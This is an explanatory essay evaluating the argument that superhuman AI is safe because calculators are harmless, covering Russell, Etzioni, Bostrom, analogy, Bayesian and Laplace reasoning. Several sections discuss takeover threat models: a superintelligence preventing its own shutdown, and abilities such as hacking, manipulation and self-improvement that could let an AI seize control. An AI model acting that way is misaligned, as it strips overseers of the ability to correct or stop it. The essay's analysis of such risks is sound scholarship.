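# The argument that superhuman AI is safe because calculators are

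## What is the argument from calculators, and who makes it?

The calculator argument holds that superhuman AI is no threat because calculators beat everyone at arithmetic and did not take over the world. It comes up in the long dispute over whether people could keep control of machines that outperform them at most things. Sceptics make similar points with chess programs, search engines, dishwashers and horses. The best-known wording comes from an opponent, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the leading textbook on AI. He included it in a list of bad arguments in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book about keeping AI under control.

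"Superhuman" can mean two different things. A machine is superhuman at a task when it does that task better than the best people, however well or badly it does other tasks. Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic in this sense. They are also narrow systems, which work in only one domain, as are chess programs and programs that predict the structure of proteins. A general system can do or learn tasks across many unrelated domains. People who worry about "superhuman AI" usually mean a general system that outperforms people in nearly every domain.

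Superhuman AI is commonly called superintelligence. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted by Wikipedia: an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom explicitly excludes the chess program Deep Fritz because it is good only at chess. His looser definition requires only "many very general cognitive domains". Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College in London, complained that Bostrom had declared AI dangerous without any detailed diagnosis of its methods. But he understood why the definition had to be broad, since computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains "from arithmetic to chess". On this reading, the definition is broad in order to exclude machines such as calculators.

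### The worry it answers

In an October 2019 article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell traced the worry to how engineers build AI now. They give a machine a fixed objective, meaning an outcome or score to aim for, and the machine looks for the best way to reach it. People are bad at writing objectives down completely and correctly. If a machine has the wrong objective, superhuman capabilities and a global reach, people may be unable to foresee or prevent the harm. He thinks switching the machine off won't help, because a superintelligent machine will have anticipated that and taken steps to prevent it.

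In *The Future of AI*, slides for a spring 2021 Berkeley course, Russell reduced this to a prediction that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than people do, and a question he credits to Alan Turing: "how do we retain control over entities more powerful than us, for ever?"

This claim is more modest than it sounds. In the book, written in 2019, Russell says that superhuman AI still needs several breakthroughs and is quite unlikely within the next few years. He also grants that nobody can prove there will be a runaway "intelligence explosion", in which machines keep improving their own design. In his January 2020 *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that Russell doesn't assume a very sudden takeoff or swarms of nanobots, only that AI will become smarter than people at some point if technology keeps advancing, and that maybe this deserves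 some worry.

The calculator argument appeals to the safety record of calculators. A sceptic of AI risk could instead deny that superhuman AI will ever exist, or argue that people would still be able to correct it.

### Russell's wording, and the names he left out

The sixth chapter of *Human Compatible* surveys replies that Russell has met, and the calculator argument comes first under the heading "Instantly regrettable remarks". Russell gives the argument as "Electronic calculators are superhuman at arithmetic", they didn't take over the world, and "therefore, there is no reason to worry about superhuman AI." The argument moves from machines that are superhuman at arithmetic to AI that is superhuman without that restriction. Russell briefly refutes it on this point, replying that arithmetic is not intelligence and that skill at it does not equip a calculator to take over the world.

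Four more remarks follow. One is that horses are stronger than people, yet nobody tries to prove that horses are safe. Another is that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so none ever will. The third is that intelligence can't be infinite, and the fourth compares superhuman AI to black holes appearing in near-Earth orbit, which nobody worries about. Russell refutes each remark, though he calls the refutations "quite unnecessary".

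Russell doesn't name the people who made these remarks, because a threat to one's life's work can lead an intelligent person to say things that they would later want to take back. He says only that they are all well-known AI researchers. The *IEEE Spectrum* article, which he adapted from the same chapter, includes three of the five remarks, omitting those about horses and black holes. There he describes them as a few of "the dozens that I have read in articles or heard at conferences". The 2021 slides include all five, again without names. The book, the article and the lecture should therefore count as one source for the calculator argument rather than three.

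Russell doesn't say who made the calculator remark, though elsewhere in the chapter he names his opponents and quotes them with references. They include the AI researchers Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, the technology writer Kevin Kelly, and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. Readers can look up those quotations and decide whether he has been fair, which they can't do for the calculator remark. All five remarks share the same clipped style, which suggests that Russell condensed them himself, and somebody who said this at a conference may well have given a reason that he left out.

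In his own chapter, Russell discusses a 2015 *Popular Science* article whose headline said that AI researchers "know better" than to share Bill Gates's fears. He points out that the journalist relied on four researchers, all of whom had said in their interviews that the long-term safety of AI was an important issue. If a summary can misrepresent named people this badly, a summary of unnamed people deserves at least as much care. This is no reason to think Russell invented the argument, since he has spent decades among AI researchers and very similar remarks exist in print with names attached. Alexander was happy to accept the attribution without asking who the authors were. In his review, he calls the chapter "the highlight of the book-as-artifact" and enjoys their implied embarrassment.

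### The closest signed versions

A short search found no article or talk in which a named researcher makes the full argument that superhuman AI is safe because calculators are, though one may exist. Several people have come close to making it.

Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, comes nearest to making this argument. In December 2014 he was responding to Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had both warned that AI might threaten humanity. In the extracts in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he uses the calculator to make a point about autonomy. To expect AI to act for its own purposes, he wrote, "is like saying a calculator will start making its own calculations". His comparison relies on the fact that a calculator does nothing until somebody presses a key, not on whether it is better than people at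 arithmetic.

Two years later, just after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, Etzioni told an audience at TEDxSeattle that it was "nothing more than a fancy calculator". GeekWire (2016) reports that he also said the victory shouldn't worry us. Together, the two remarks closely resemble Russell's item, in that a machine beats the best human, but the machine is a kind of calculator, so we shouldn't worry. However, the remark about not worrying is the reporter's paraphrase, and the reason given for it is that AlphaGo is good at almost nothing except Go.

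Etzioni gives the full reasoning in an October 2017 lecture, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* He sorts things by how intelligent and how autonomous they are. His example of high autonomy and low intelligence is teenagers drinking on a Saturday night. AlphaGo is the reverse, since it can choose a move but can't decide to play a different game. Computer viruses have no intelligence but are dangerous because they copy themselves from machine to machine. He concludes that the danger comes with autonomy, and that the AI of 2017 had almost none.

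Etzioni doesn't conclude that AI is safe, and he says explicitly that he isn't suggesting everything's fine. He wants an "impregnable" off switch on every AI system and rules for AI applications, and autonomous weapons frighten him. He tells a story in which he asks a digital assistant to free up space on his hard drive, and it deletes a dataset that took years to assemble and a funding proposal with all its copies. Etzioni used the story to show that machines lack common sense, but it also illustrates Russell's worry about badly specified objectives, and the two would probably agree about what went wrong. They might also agree about AlphaGo. Etzioni warns in O'Reilly's *What AI needs is a dose of realism* that superhuman success at a narrow task like Go doesn't carry over to even human-level performance on a broad range of tasks.

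The *Popular Science* article *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) comes close to making this argument. It says that a search algorithm finds results faster than any human could, yet is never going to "suddenly grow a code of ethics". The algorithm is superhuman at a task and obviously not dangerous. But the article uses the example to argue that superintelligence won't arise by accident. Its next sentence says that only a science-fiction writer, or someone who isn't a computer scientist, could imagine the puzzle of general intelligence "suddenly, miraculously solving itself". This leaves open whether superintelligence would be safe if it did arise.

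The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses a dishwasher as his example. Rovira and Lana (2021), in *Russell on "Living with artificial intelligence"*, an exchange on an email list for digital humanities scholars, collect the relevant passages, which Lana calls the "dishwasher argument". In the clearest one, Floridi says that a dishwasher may clean the dishes better than he does, but that it doesn't follow that it cleans them the way he does or "needs any intelligence in achieving its task". Lana attributes this passage to both a 2010 book by Floridi and a 2019 paper by Floridi and Josh Cowls. Floridi made a similar point in 2009, with Mariarosaria Taddeo and Matteo Turilli, about Google correcting people's spelling. His argument is about whether doing a job well shows intelligence, so someone could accept it and still fear a machine that did a great many jobs well without intelligence.

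Another version of the argument is about mathematicians. The World Economic Forum's *Calculators didn't replace mathematicians, and AI won't replace humans* (2019) has the whole argument in its title, and much of the text promotes a company's purchasing software. Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* makes the argument more seriously. "Computer" was a job title for centuries, and NASA relied on human computers such as Katherine Johnson for the early space missions. A smart watch now does their sums billions of times faster, yet NASA's programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists far outnumber the human computers it employed in the 1960s. Faster calculation opened up new problems that needed people to work on them. The piece opens with Musk's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and offers this history to anyone worried about mass unemployment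 "or worse", but its evidence and conclusion are about jobs. A reader could easily come away thinking that it had rebutted Musk's claim.

People still make arguments of this type. At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, distinguished systems that perform impressively in narrow domains, such as bar exams and mathematical olympiads, from systems that are really intelligent. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026), he was asked whether superintelligence would come in the near term and said it probably wouldn't.

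The arguments made by named people rest on a lack of autonomy, how far AI still has to go, what counts as intelligence, or the history of employment. The inference that a general system is safe because calculators have been harmless appears only in Russell's version.

### Calculators in other arguments

Not every mention of calculators in this debate cites their safety record as reassurance. *Superintelligence is coming soon*, on the website AI Myths, uses a calculator to criticize loose definitions. It argues that if superintelligence just means exceeding human intelligence, then "a basic calculator is superintelligent", and so are dogs when the task is catching drug smugglers. The complaint is fair, and Bostrom's definition avoids the problem, as the article acknowledges. The article does reassure the reader, but because only narrow AI exists and nothing general is close. Unlike the point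 about definitions, that claim about the state of technology can go out of date.

The other use of the calculator example fits the argument of Kelly (2017), *The AI Cargo Cult*, which Russell cites by its other title, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, holds that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A calculator illustrates this because it is far ahead of people on one dimension and has no ability on the others. But this conclusion is hard to reconcile with the calculator argument, because if "superhuman AI" has no meaning, calculators can't show that superhuman AI is harmless.

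## Is the harmlessness of calculators evidence about superhuman AI?

Russell's version of the calculator argument moves from the fact that calculators haven't taken over the world to the conclusion that superhuman AI won't either, but nothing in it connects the two. Whoever made the remark presumably had some connection in mind, perhaps a general rule about superhuman things, a good track record, or just a sense that calculators and AI are alike.

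### As a deduction

The quickest way to repair the argument is to add a rule that nothing superhuman at even one task is a threat. The argument is then valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The rule covers a general system that beats people at nearly everything, since that system also beats them at something. But the conclusion now depends entirely on that rule, and one harmless example is very weak evidence for a rule so general.

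The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an ancestor of this pattern in Aristotle, who called it the argument from example. In his example, someone argues that Athens would be wrong to fight its neighbour Thebes. The Thebans had fought their own neighbours, the Phocians, and it was bad for them. So fighting neighbours is bad, and Athens should not fight Thebes. The first step generalises from one case and the second is a deduction. One can also treat the general claim as a hidden premise and ask what else supports it. Aristotle's claim has reasonable support, since it's easy to think of reasons why wars between neighbours go badly. It's much harder to think of reasons why superhuman things should be safe. The same pattern of argument would conclude that atomic bombs are safe because firecrackers also explode and have never levelled a city.

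The rule seems more plausible than it is because the meaning of "superhuman" shifts from narrow to broad, a fallacy called equivocation. If the word keeps its narrow meaning throughout, the rule implies that a machine that beats people at any single task is safe, no matter what else it can do. Calculators aren't superhuman in the broad sense, so using that meaning throughout leaves the argument without its only example.

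### As an induction

A sceptic could argue that superhuman machines have been safe so far, so the next one will probably be safe too, even if the rule has exceptions. This inductive argument depends on the reference class, the group of past cases from which the sceptic generalises.

Calculators belong to the class of machines that outperform people at one task. Even if that class has a clean safety record, superhuman AI of the kind that worries Russell would belong to a different class, general systems that outperform people at nearly everything, and that class has no record to generalise from. Someone already worried about AI could choose another class, such as encounters between a more intelligent species and less intelligent ones. That record is discouraging, since Russell thinks chimpanzees and gorillas survive only because people allow it. These records can't show which class to use.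 Choosing one requires a view about what makes a thing dangerous, and once someone has that view, calculators add little evidence.

Russell also argues from a single past case. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times* the next morning and then thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If Russell meant this case to prove that superhuman AI will arrive, his argument would be no better than the calculator argument, because experts have also been right to call many things impossible, such as perpetual motion.

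Russell concludes only that betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy, and he adds that success in AI isn't certain. One counterexample is enough to show that eminent physicists can be wrong about what is impossible. In the same way, calculators are enough to show that not every superhuman machine is dangerous, but Russell never claimed otherwise.

### As an analogy

The fairest way to read the remark is probably as an argument from analogy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, such an argument starts with two things that are alike in some known respects and concludes that, because the first has a further feature, the second probably has it too. Here, the argument is that calculators and superhuman AI are both machines that outperform people, and calculators are harmless, so superhuman AI probably is too.

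Arguments like this can be good. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways lightning resembles the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and noise. Metal points attract the fluid, so he thought they might attract lightning too, and he proposed an experiment to find out. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that several have moons and that they turn on their axes. He concluded only that it was "not unreasonable to think" that something might live there. John Stuart Mill thought even that went too far, apparently because he believed people knew too little about the planets to say what else might matter.

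Unlike Franklin's and Reid's arguments, the calculator argument goes from a single likeness to a very confident conclusion, that there is no reason to worry. Mill's complaint applies fairly strongly to it, because nobody has studied a general system that outperforms people at nearly everything.

More similarities between calculators and superhuman AI wouldn't necessarily strengthen the argument, because some similarities are irrelevant to its conclusion. In an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as" works logically the same way for swans as "is congruent with" does for lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent lines do too. John Norton, another philosopher of science, writes in *The Material Theory of Induction* that "bare analogy authorizes too many inferences".

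Philosophers have tried to say what separates good analogies from bad ones. Mary Hesse required a causal connection between the shared features and the feature being inferred. Paul Bartha later proposed a looser test, which requires some clear connection in the familiar case and no critical disanalogy, meaning no known difference that would break that connection in the new case.

The calculator argument fails because a calculator's skill at arithmetic isn't what makes it harmless. A calculator that was slower than an office clerk and often wrong would be no more likely to take over the world than a good one. Calculators must be harmless for some other reason, such as that they do nothing until somebody presses a key, and the argument doesn't show that this reason will also apply to superhuman AI.

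A sceptic could object that Hesse requires too much. Franklin knew of a strong correlation between his twelve properties and the attraction of points, but not of any causal connection, and the encyclopedia uses his case as an objection to her view. But the calculator argument doesn't even have a correlation. If being superhuman were correlated with being harmless, machines that perform worse than people would have to be more dangerous than machines that perform better, and nobody has suggested that they are.

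Calculators and superhuman AI both outperform people, and this similarity may even count against the conclusion that such AI is safe. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which some take as a sign that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica now than it was in ancient times, because it is colder. But ancient Mars is the better candidate for life, because cold makes life harder and the microbes survive in spite of it. Outperforming people is plausibly like the cold in this example. It would help a machine that was working against people, so if it affects safety at all, calculators are harmless in spite of it.

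Norton thinks that an analogy works when some fact covers both cases. Galileo could infer that the moon has mountains from points of light just beyond the edge of its sunlit part because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. A sceptic could look for a similar fact about machines. If every AI that people build will do nothing until someone gives it an instruction, as a calculator does, that would be a serious reason for reassurance, though one unrelated to being superhuman. Etzioni made roughly this point about autonomy in 2014.

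### How much should calculators change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, can be used to work out how much, if at all, the harmlessness of calculators supports the claim that superhuman AI is safe. Evidence should change someone's mind to the extent that it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. The numbers that follow are made up for illustration.

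Suppose that someone gives a 10% chance that general superhuman AI would be dangerous. If it would be dangerous, they think there was a 99% chance that calculators would turn out harmless anyway. If it wouldn't be, they think that harmless calculators were certain. Now picture 1,000 possible worlds. General superhuman AI is dangerous in 100 of them, and calculators are harmless in 99 of those. In the other 900 worlds, calculators are always harmless. That leaves 999 worlds with harmless calculators, and AI is dangerous in 99 of them, which is about 9.9%. As a formula:

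(0.10 × 0.99) ÷ (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 1.00) = 0.099 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.099

The harmlessness of calculators therefore lowers the estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point. If the 99% figure were 50% instead, the estimate would fall to about 5.3%, a much larger change. But a sceptic who thinks 99% is too high has to explain why people who fear general systems pursuing badly chosen objectives should have expected trouble from calculators, since Russell's theory gives no reason to expect it.

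Even lowering the estimate from 10% to 9.9% is probably too much, because anyone who estimates 10% today already knows that calculators are harmless. Lowering it again would count that fact twice.

Other evidence could be much stronger. For example, general agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions across many domains, might have wide access to computers and accounts for a year without anything serious going wrong. If the probability of such a year is 50% given that general superhuman AI is dangerous and 95% given that it isn't, seeing one would lower the estimated probability of danger from 10% to about 5.5%. It would take 64 independent facts as strong as the one about calculators to have the same effect. Calculators, dishwashers and chess programs don't provide independent evidence, because they are harmless for much the same reasons.

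| Evidence (all numbers invented) | How likely if general superhuman AI is dangerous | How likely if it isn't | Chance of danger, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculators are harmless | 99% | 100% | 9.9% |
| A year of general agents, no serious incident | 50% | 95% | 5.5% |
| A year of general agents, at least one serious incident | 50% | 5% | 52.6% |

The last row uses the same assumptions as the one above it. Anyone who is reassured by a quiet year has to accept that a bad year would be alarming, and with these numbers the alarm should be much greater than the reassurance. The sceptic takes no such risk by citing calculators, because nobody expected them to do any harm.

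### Counting harmless machines

Sceptics could reply that they also have evidence from chess programs, search engines, dishwashers and, if animals count, horses. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for this situation. It assumes at the start that every possible rate of harm, from never to always, is equally likely. After *n* harmless cases in a row, it gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance that the next one is harmful.

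The formula comes from averaging over all possible rates of harm. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* harmless cases is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Averaged over every *p* from 0 to 1, this is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of *n* harmless cases followed by a harmful one, averaged in the same way, is 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)). Dividing the second average by the first gives 1/(*n* + 2).

With calculators alone, *n* is 1 and the chance that the next kind of machine is harmful is one in three. The five examples above lower it to one in seven. If 98 kinds of machine had all been harmless, the chance would still be 1%, and getting it down to one in a million would take 999,998 harmless kinds. A 1% chance is high if the harm is that people permanently lose control of their future.

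The same rule applies to years. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of objections to AI risk, lists the objection that AI has been around for 65 years without destroying humanity and so is unlikely to do so in future. Given those 65 years, Laplace's rule puts the chance of disaster at about 1.5% for the next year and almost 50% for the next 65 years. The second figure isn't credible, because the rule starts from the assumption that disaster is as likely as not in the first year, which is far too pessimistic, and 65 years isn't long enough to correct it. But a sceptic who wants a lower number needs some reason besides the clean record to think disaster is unlikely.

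A worse problem with using the rule here is that it assumes the next case comes from the same population as the earlier ones, and the two sides disagree about whether superhuman AI belongs in the same population as dishwashers. Counting differently doesn't get around this. People have made an enormous number of calculators, and counting each one separately shrinks the estimated chance of harm almost to nothing. That is an excellent estimate for the next calculator, but it applies to superhuman AI only if the two belong to the same population.

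The absence of human extinction from the historical record is also weak evidence that past machines were safe. If one had killed everybody, nobody would be left to examine the record, so anyone who examines it will find no extinction, however dangerous the past was. This applies only to disasters that leave no survivors. A machine that killed ten million people would have left billions to write about it, so the absence of smaller disasters is some evidence about how dangerous machines have been so far.

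### Russell's replies

Russell's brief reply to the calculator remark is that "intelligence is not the same as arithmetic". The same reply works for the remark about horses, with physical strength in place of arithmetic. His article for *IEEE Spectrum* omits the replies because he thinks the remarks "hardly merit refutation".

The reply that arithmetic isn't intelligence is correct, and this difference between calculators and superhuman AI is relevant, but the reply doesn't explain why it matters. A reader could accept the reply and still ask why intelligence would equip a machine to take over the world when arithmetic, strength and skill at chess don't.

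Russell answers this more than a hundred pages earlier, where he defines machines as intelligent "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives". On this definition, a more intelligent machine is better at achieving its objectives, which includes getting past people who are in its way. Skill at arithmetic alone doesn't give a machine that ability. The definition makes the reply much more convincing but also easier to attack, because a sceptic can deny that future AI will have objectives in the relevant sense, or that being good at achieving them in one setting carries over to the rest of the world.

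The conclusion of the remark about horses is that nobody needs to worry about *proving* that AI systems are safe, which is different from saying that AI is harmless. It looks like a dig at Russell, whose research programme aims at AI that is provably beneficial. The remark has a point, because people accept many things as safe enough without a proof, including horses, and the fact that horses can't take over the world doesn't answer that. A better answer is that people have handled horses for thousands of years and know roughly what they do when frightened, but have no such experience with superhuman AI. Horses are also an awkward example for a sceptic, since they are stronger than people and people are still in charge. If that is because people are cleverer, then an AI cleverer than people is a reason for concern.

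The last of these remarks is that no machine has ever killed millions of people and that, "by induction, it cannot happen in the future". Russell replies that there is a first time for everything, and that before it there are always zero examples. This refutes "cannot" but not "probably won't", because there are also zero examples of things that never happen. Laplace's rule is more useful against the weaker claim, since it shows how little reassurance a run of harmless cases gives even if we assume the next case is like the others.

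### What reviewers and surveys made of it

In his Slate Star Codex review, Scott Alexander asks whether Russell is too contemptuous of some of the counterarguments, and decides that he isn't. He praises Russell's skill at showing that an argument proves too much, meaning that the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. But Alexander takes his examples from elsewhere in the chapter and never quotes the calculator remark, so we can learn little about this particular argument from his general approval of the section.

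Kanta Dihal's verdict is more telling because she doesn't share Russell's priorities. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (2020), her review of the book for *Physics Today*, she calls herself a sceptic and complains that too many people write about superintelligence when algorithmic injustice and other harms from existing AI are more pressing. She had reason to go easy on an argument for not worrying about superintelligence, yet she introduces the one about calculators and horses as "an easy one" for Russell to debunk, and moves on. Her own doubts are about how many people should work on the problem, and she thinks only a few should.

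The argument appears in Yampolskiy's survey, which sorts objections to AI risk into six categories. The calculator remark comes near the end of the miscellaneous category, among arguments he considers too weak to be worth describing. He reprints all five of Russell's remarks and says that refuting them seems unnecessary "given low quality of the original statements". The survey isn't a second source for the argument, because it takes the remark from Russell's book and gives no sign that Yampolskiy had met it elsewhere. He isn't a neutral judge either, since he compares AI risk denial to climate change denial and spends part of the paper on how to reduce denial of AI risk.

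Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), sorts the objections by the kind of mistake they think each one involves, which leaves little room for an objection to be right. A footnote records an argument similar to the "zero examples" remark, that there has been no catastrophe on this scale yet and so there won't be one. They say that using the past to predict the future of AI "stands on shaky ground". That seems fair, but it also applies to arguments from the past that AI is dangerous. If AI is too different from past machines for their safety to reassure us, then the fate of the gorillas shouldn't worry us much either, unless there is some reason to think that AI resembles people in the way that matters.

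In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss the three arguments they believe are most common in the media, and the calculator argument isn't one of them. The first is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. The other two are the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They acknowledge that other arguments are in circulation. Since they drew on articles, blog posts and social media, they could easily have missed an argument that researchers mostly make to each other at conferences. But if the calculator argument were common in public debate, seven philosophers and policy researchers looking for popular arguments would probably have come across it.

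None of these writers defends the argument. A defender could say that it was never meant as a proof, only as a quick and rather funny reply to people who use the word "superhuman" as if it were frightening in itself. The argument works as a retort to a headline. But Russell's version concludes that there is no reason to worry about superhuman AI, and defending that would require stating the missing premise and giving reasons for it. Swoboda and colleagues write out the unstated premises of each of the three arguments they examine before testing them, but Yampolskiy saw no need to do so for the calculator argument.

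## Why is a calculator harmless, and what would make a machine dangerous?

Russell's reply that arithmetic isn't intelligence doesn't explain what keeps a calculator harmless. A better explanation starts with what happens inside one.

Suppose someone multiplies 47 by 36 on a pocket calculator. Each key closes an electrical contact. A chip checks the contacts many times a second, and when it finds one closed, it stores the matching digit or a code for the operation. The equals key starts a fixed program that the manufacturer built into the chip. In a simple design, the program adds 47 six times to get 282, adds 470 three times to get 1,410, and adds the two totals. The chip turns on the parts of the display that form 1692 and goes back to checking the keys. If nobody presses a key for a few minutes, many models switch themselves off.

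### Five things a calculator lacks

A calculator has no breadth across domains. Its skill at multiplication doesn't help it replace a low battery. A machine without breadth can't deal with obstacles that differ in kind from its task, and most ways of stopping a calculator, such as putting it in a drawer, aren't arithmetic problems.

A calculator also has no objective that it pursues over time. If somebody clears the display, nothing in the device acts to restore the number. A thermostat, by contrast, turns the heating back on when an open window cools the room. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, which includes thermostats. Here, the term means only something that chooses a series of actions to reach an objective. A calculator doesn't do this, so it has no plans that people could interfere with and no reason to resist them.

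Third, a calculator has no model of the world or the people in it. Its chip stores digits and operation codes, and it follows the same steps whether 47 refers to theatre tickets or warheads. A machine with no representation of people can't deceive them or foresee that someone is about to switch it off.

A calculator can affect the world only through the numbers it displays. A wrong answer could lead an engineer to build a weak bridge, but only if the engineer trusted it, because the calculator can't order the steel itself.

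Finally, a calculator can't learn or get help. After a million multiplications it is no better at them, and it can't copy itself or pay someone to do what it can't. Testing therefore works well, because a calculator that passes its tests in the factory will have the same abilities ten years later.

Adding one of these features wouldn't make a calculator dangerous. With an internet connection, it would still do nothing until somebody pressed a key. A printed encyclopedia has breadth, and a thermostat has a crude objective and a means of acting on it, yet both are harmless. The features matter much more in combination, because each one makes the others more useful. For example, a machine with an objective has a use for its model of people, because it can use the model to predict which actions might work.

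### Which abilities would bring power?

Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's notes on the sixth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises his list of six abilities that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A program that hacks better than any individual hacker wouldn't have the hacking superpower if the world's security engineers could stop it by working together.

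Arithmetic contributes to all six. Training a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, consists largely of multiplying and adding, so a machine improving its own intelligence would do a lot of arithmetic, but it would first have to work out what to change. Strategists multiply probabilities by payoffs after they have thought of some plans and guessed the numbers. A campaign manager needs poll percentages and also some idea of what would change a voter's mind. Engineers calculate the load on a design, but one of them has to draw it first. A company's accounts are only useful if it has something to sell.

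Faster arithmetic would be little help even in hacking, where it seems most useful because encryption depends on it. All the computing power in the universe isn't enough to crack a 2,048-bit RSA key, a common type of encryption key, by brute force, according to *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. A hacker would do better to look for a mistake in the software or talk an employee into giving up a password, and making a calculator a billion times faster would bring it no closer to doing either.

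A machine made of arithmetic isn't necessarily safe. Every step a neural network takes is a calculation, so Etzioni's description of AlphaGo as a fancy calculator was accurate in a sense. Someone with a pocket calculator, a copy of the network and an enormous amount of time could work out its next move by hand. But a machine's safety depends on what its calculations produce together, which in a pocket calculator is a product or a square root.

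A machine might not need to start with all six abilities. According to the summary of Bostrom's chapter, an AI with strong skills in AI research might build its own social skills. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried that a program superhuman only at trading shares might gather a large part of the world's wealth and disrupt the economy. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before tolerating that, and that people would go back to signing paper on the trading floor. The reply is plausible as long as people notice in time and the program can do nothing but trade. Still, a program that only trades has a much more direct way to gain power than one that only does arithmetic.

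### Benthall's case for going task by task

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, thinks that broad talk of "intelligence" makes the danger look greater than it is. He proposes looking separately at the tasks that a machine would have to get better at, and asking how hard each is to improve. His target is the intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement. He starts with Bostrom's own model:

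dI/dt = O ÷ R

Here *I* is the machine's intelligence, *O* is the effort put into improving it, and *R* is "recalcitrance", or how hard the machine is to improve. If the effort grows with intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that recalcitrance might grow too, perhaps because the machine makes the easy improvements first.

An invented example shows how much recalcitrance matters. A machine starts with an intelligence of 1, gets no outside help, and each month applies effort equal to a tenth of its current intelligence. If recalcitrance stays at 1, intelligence reaches about 22,000 after 100 months. If recalcitrance always equals intelligence, the machine gains 0.1 every month and reaches only 11, though the two machines would look almost the same in the first month.

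Benthall then examines prediction, which he considers part of nearly every other intelligent task, including hacking and manipulation. A machine can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. It can't improve on a perfectly accurate calculation, and its hardware limits its speed. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions except by learning from data. That leaves hardware and data, which it has to get from outside. He concludes that people worried about AI should focus on who has access to data and storage.

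Benthall's argument is useful against the idea that a machine in a sealed box could become omnipotent just by thinking. It is less reassuring about a machine that can get hardware by renting computers and data by running experiments. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* also examines the limits of prediction, and concludes that they are real but don't set much of a meaningful upper bound on what AI could do. Russell's worry also doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Benthall says that his own argument is "not a decisive argument", and that seems right. But his method of going through tasks one by one is a good one, and it counts against the calculator argument too, because calculators can do almost none of those tasks.

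### Gorillas and cats

The usual reason for expecting intelligence to bring power is a comparison with other animals. People are weaker than gorillas, but Bostrom (2016, first published 2014) observes in *Superintelligence* that the gorillas' fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. He attributes this to capabilities of the human brain that other brains lack. Russell makes the same comparison with chimpanzees, and adds that they probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. So a chimpanzee may be superhuman at one task, as a calculator is, without its species gaining any power from it. People endangered gorillas without needing to hate them, because they wanted the land that gorillas live on.

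The comparison underlies the question of control that Russell credits to Turing. In 1951, Turing told an audience in Manchester that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control."

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. In his review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, he points out that brains grew much more before people appeared than they did afterwards, without any comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* may be right that Davis attacks claims stronger than Bostrom's, such as that intelligence brings "virtual omnipotence", but this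 doesn't answer his point about elephants.

The reading group's notes suggest that human power is better explained by how good people became at storing and passing on what they learned. One participant thought that people 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to anyone alive today, although their brains were much like ours. Another replied that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. If culture explains human power, the gorilla comparison is weaker evidence about raw intelligence. But that is little comfort, because software is very good at passing things on. MIRI points out that when one copy of a program learns a skill, the others can have it almost at once, and that all of them could start from everything people have written down.

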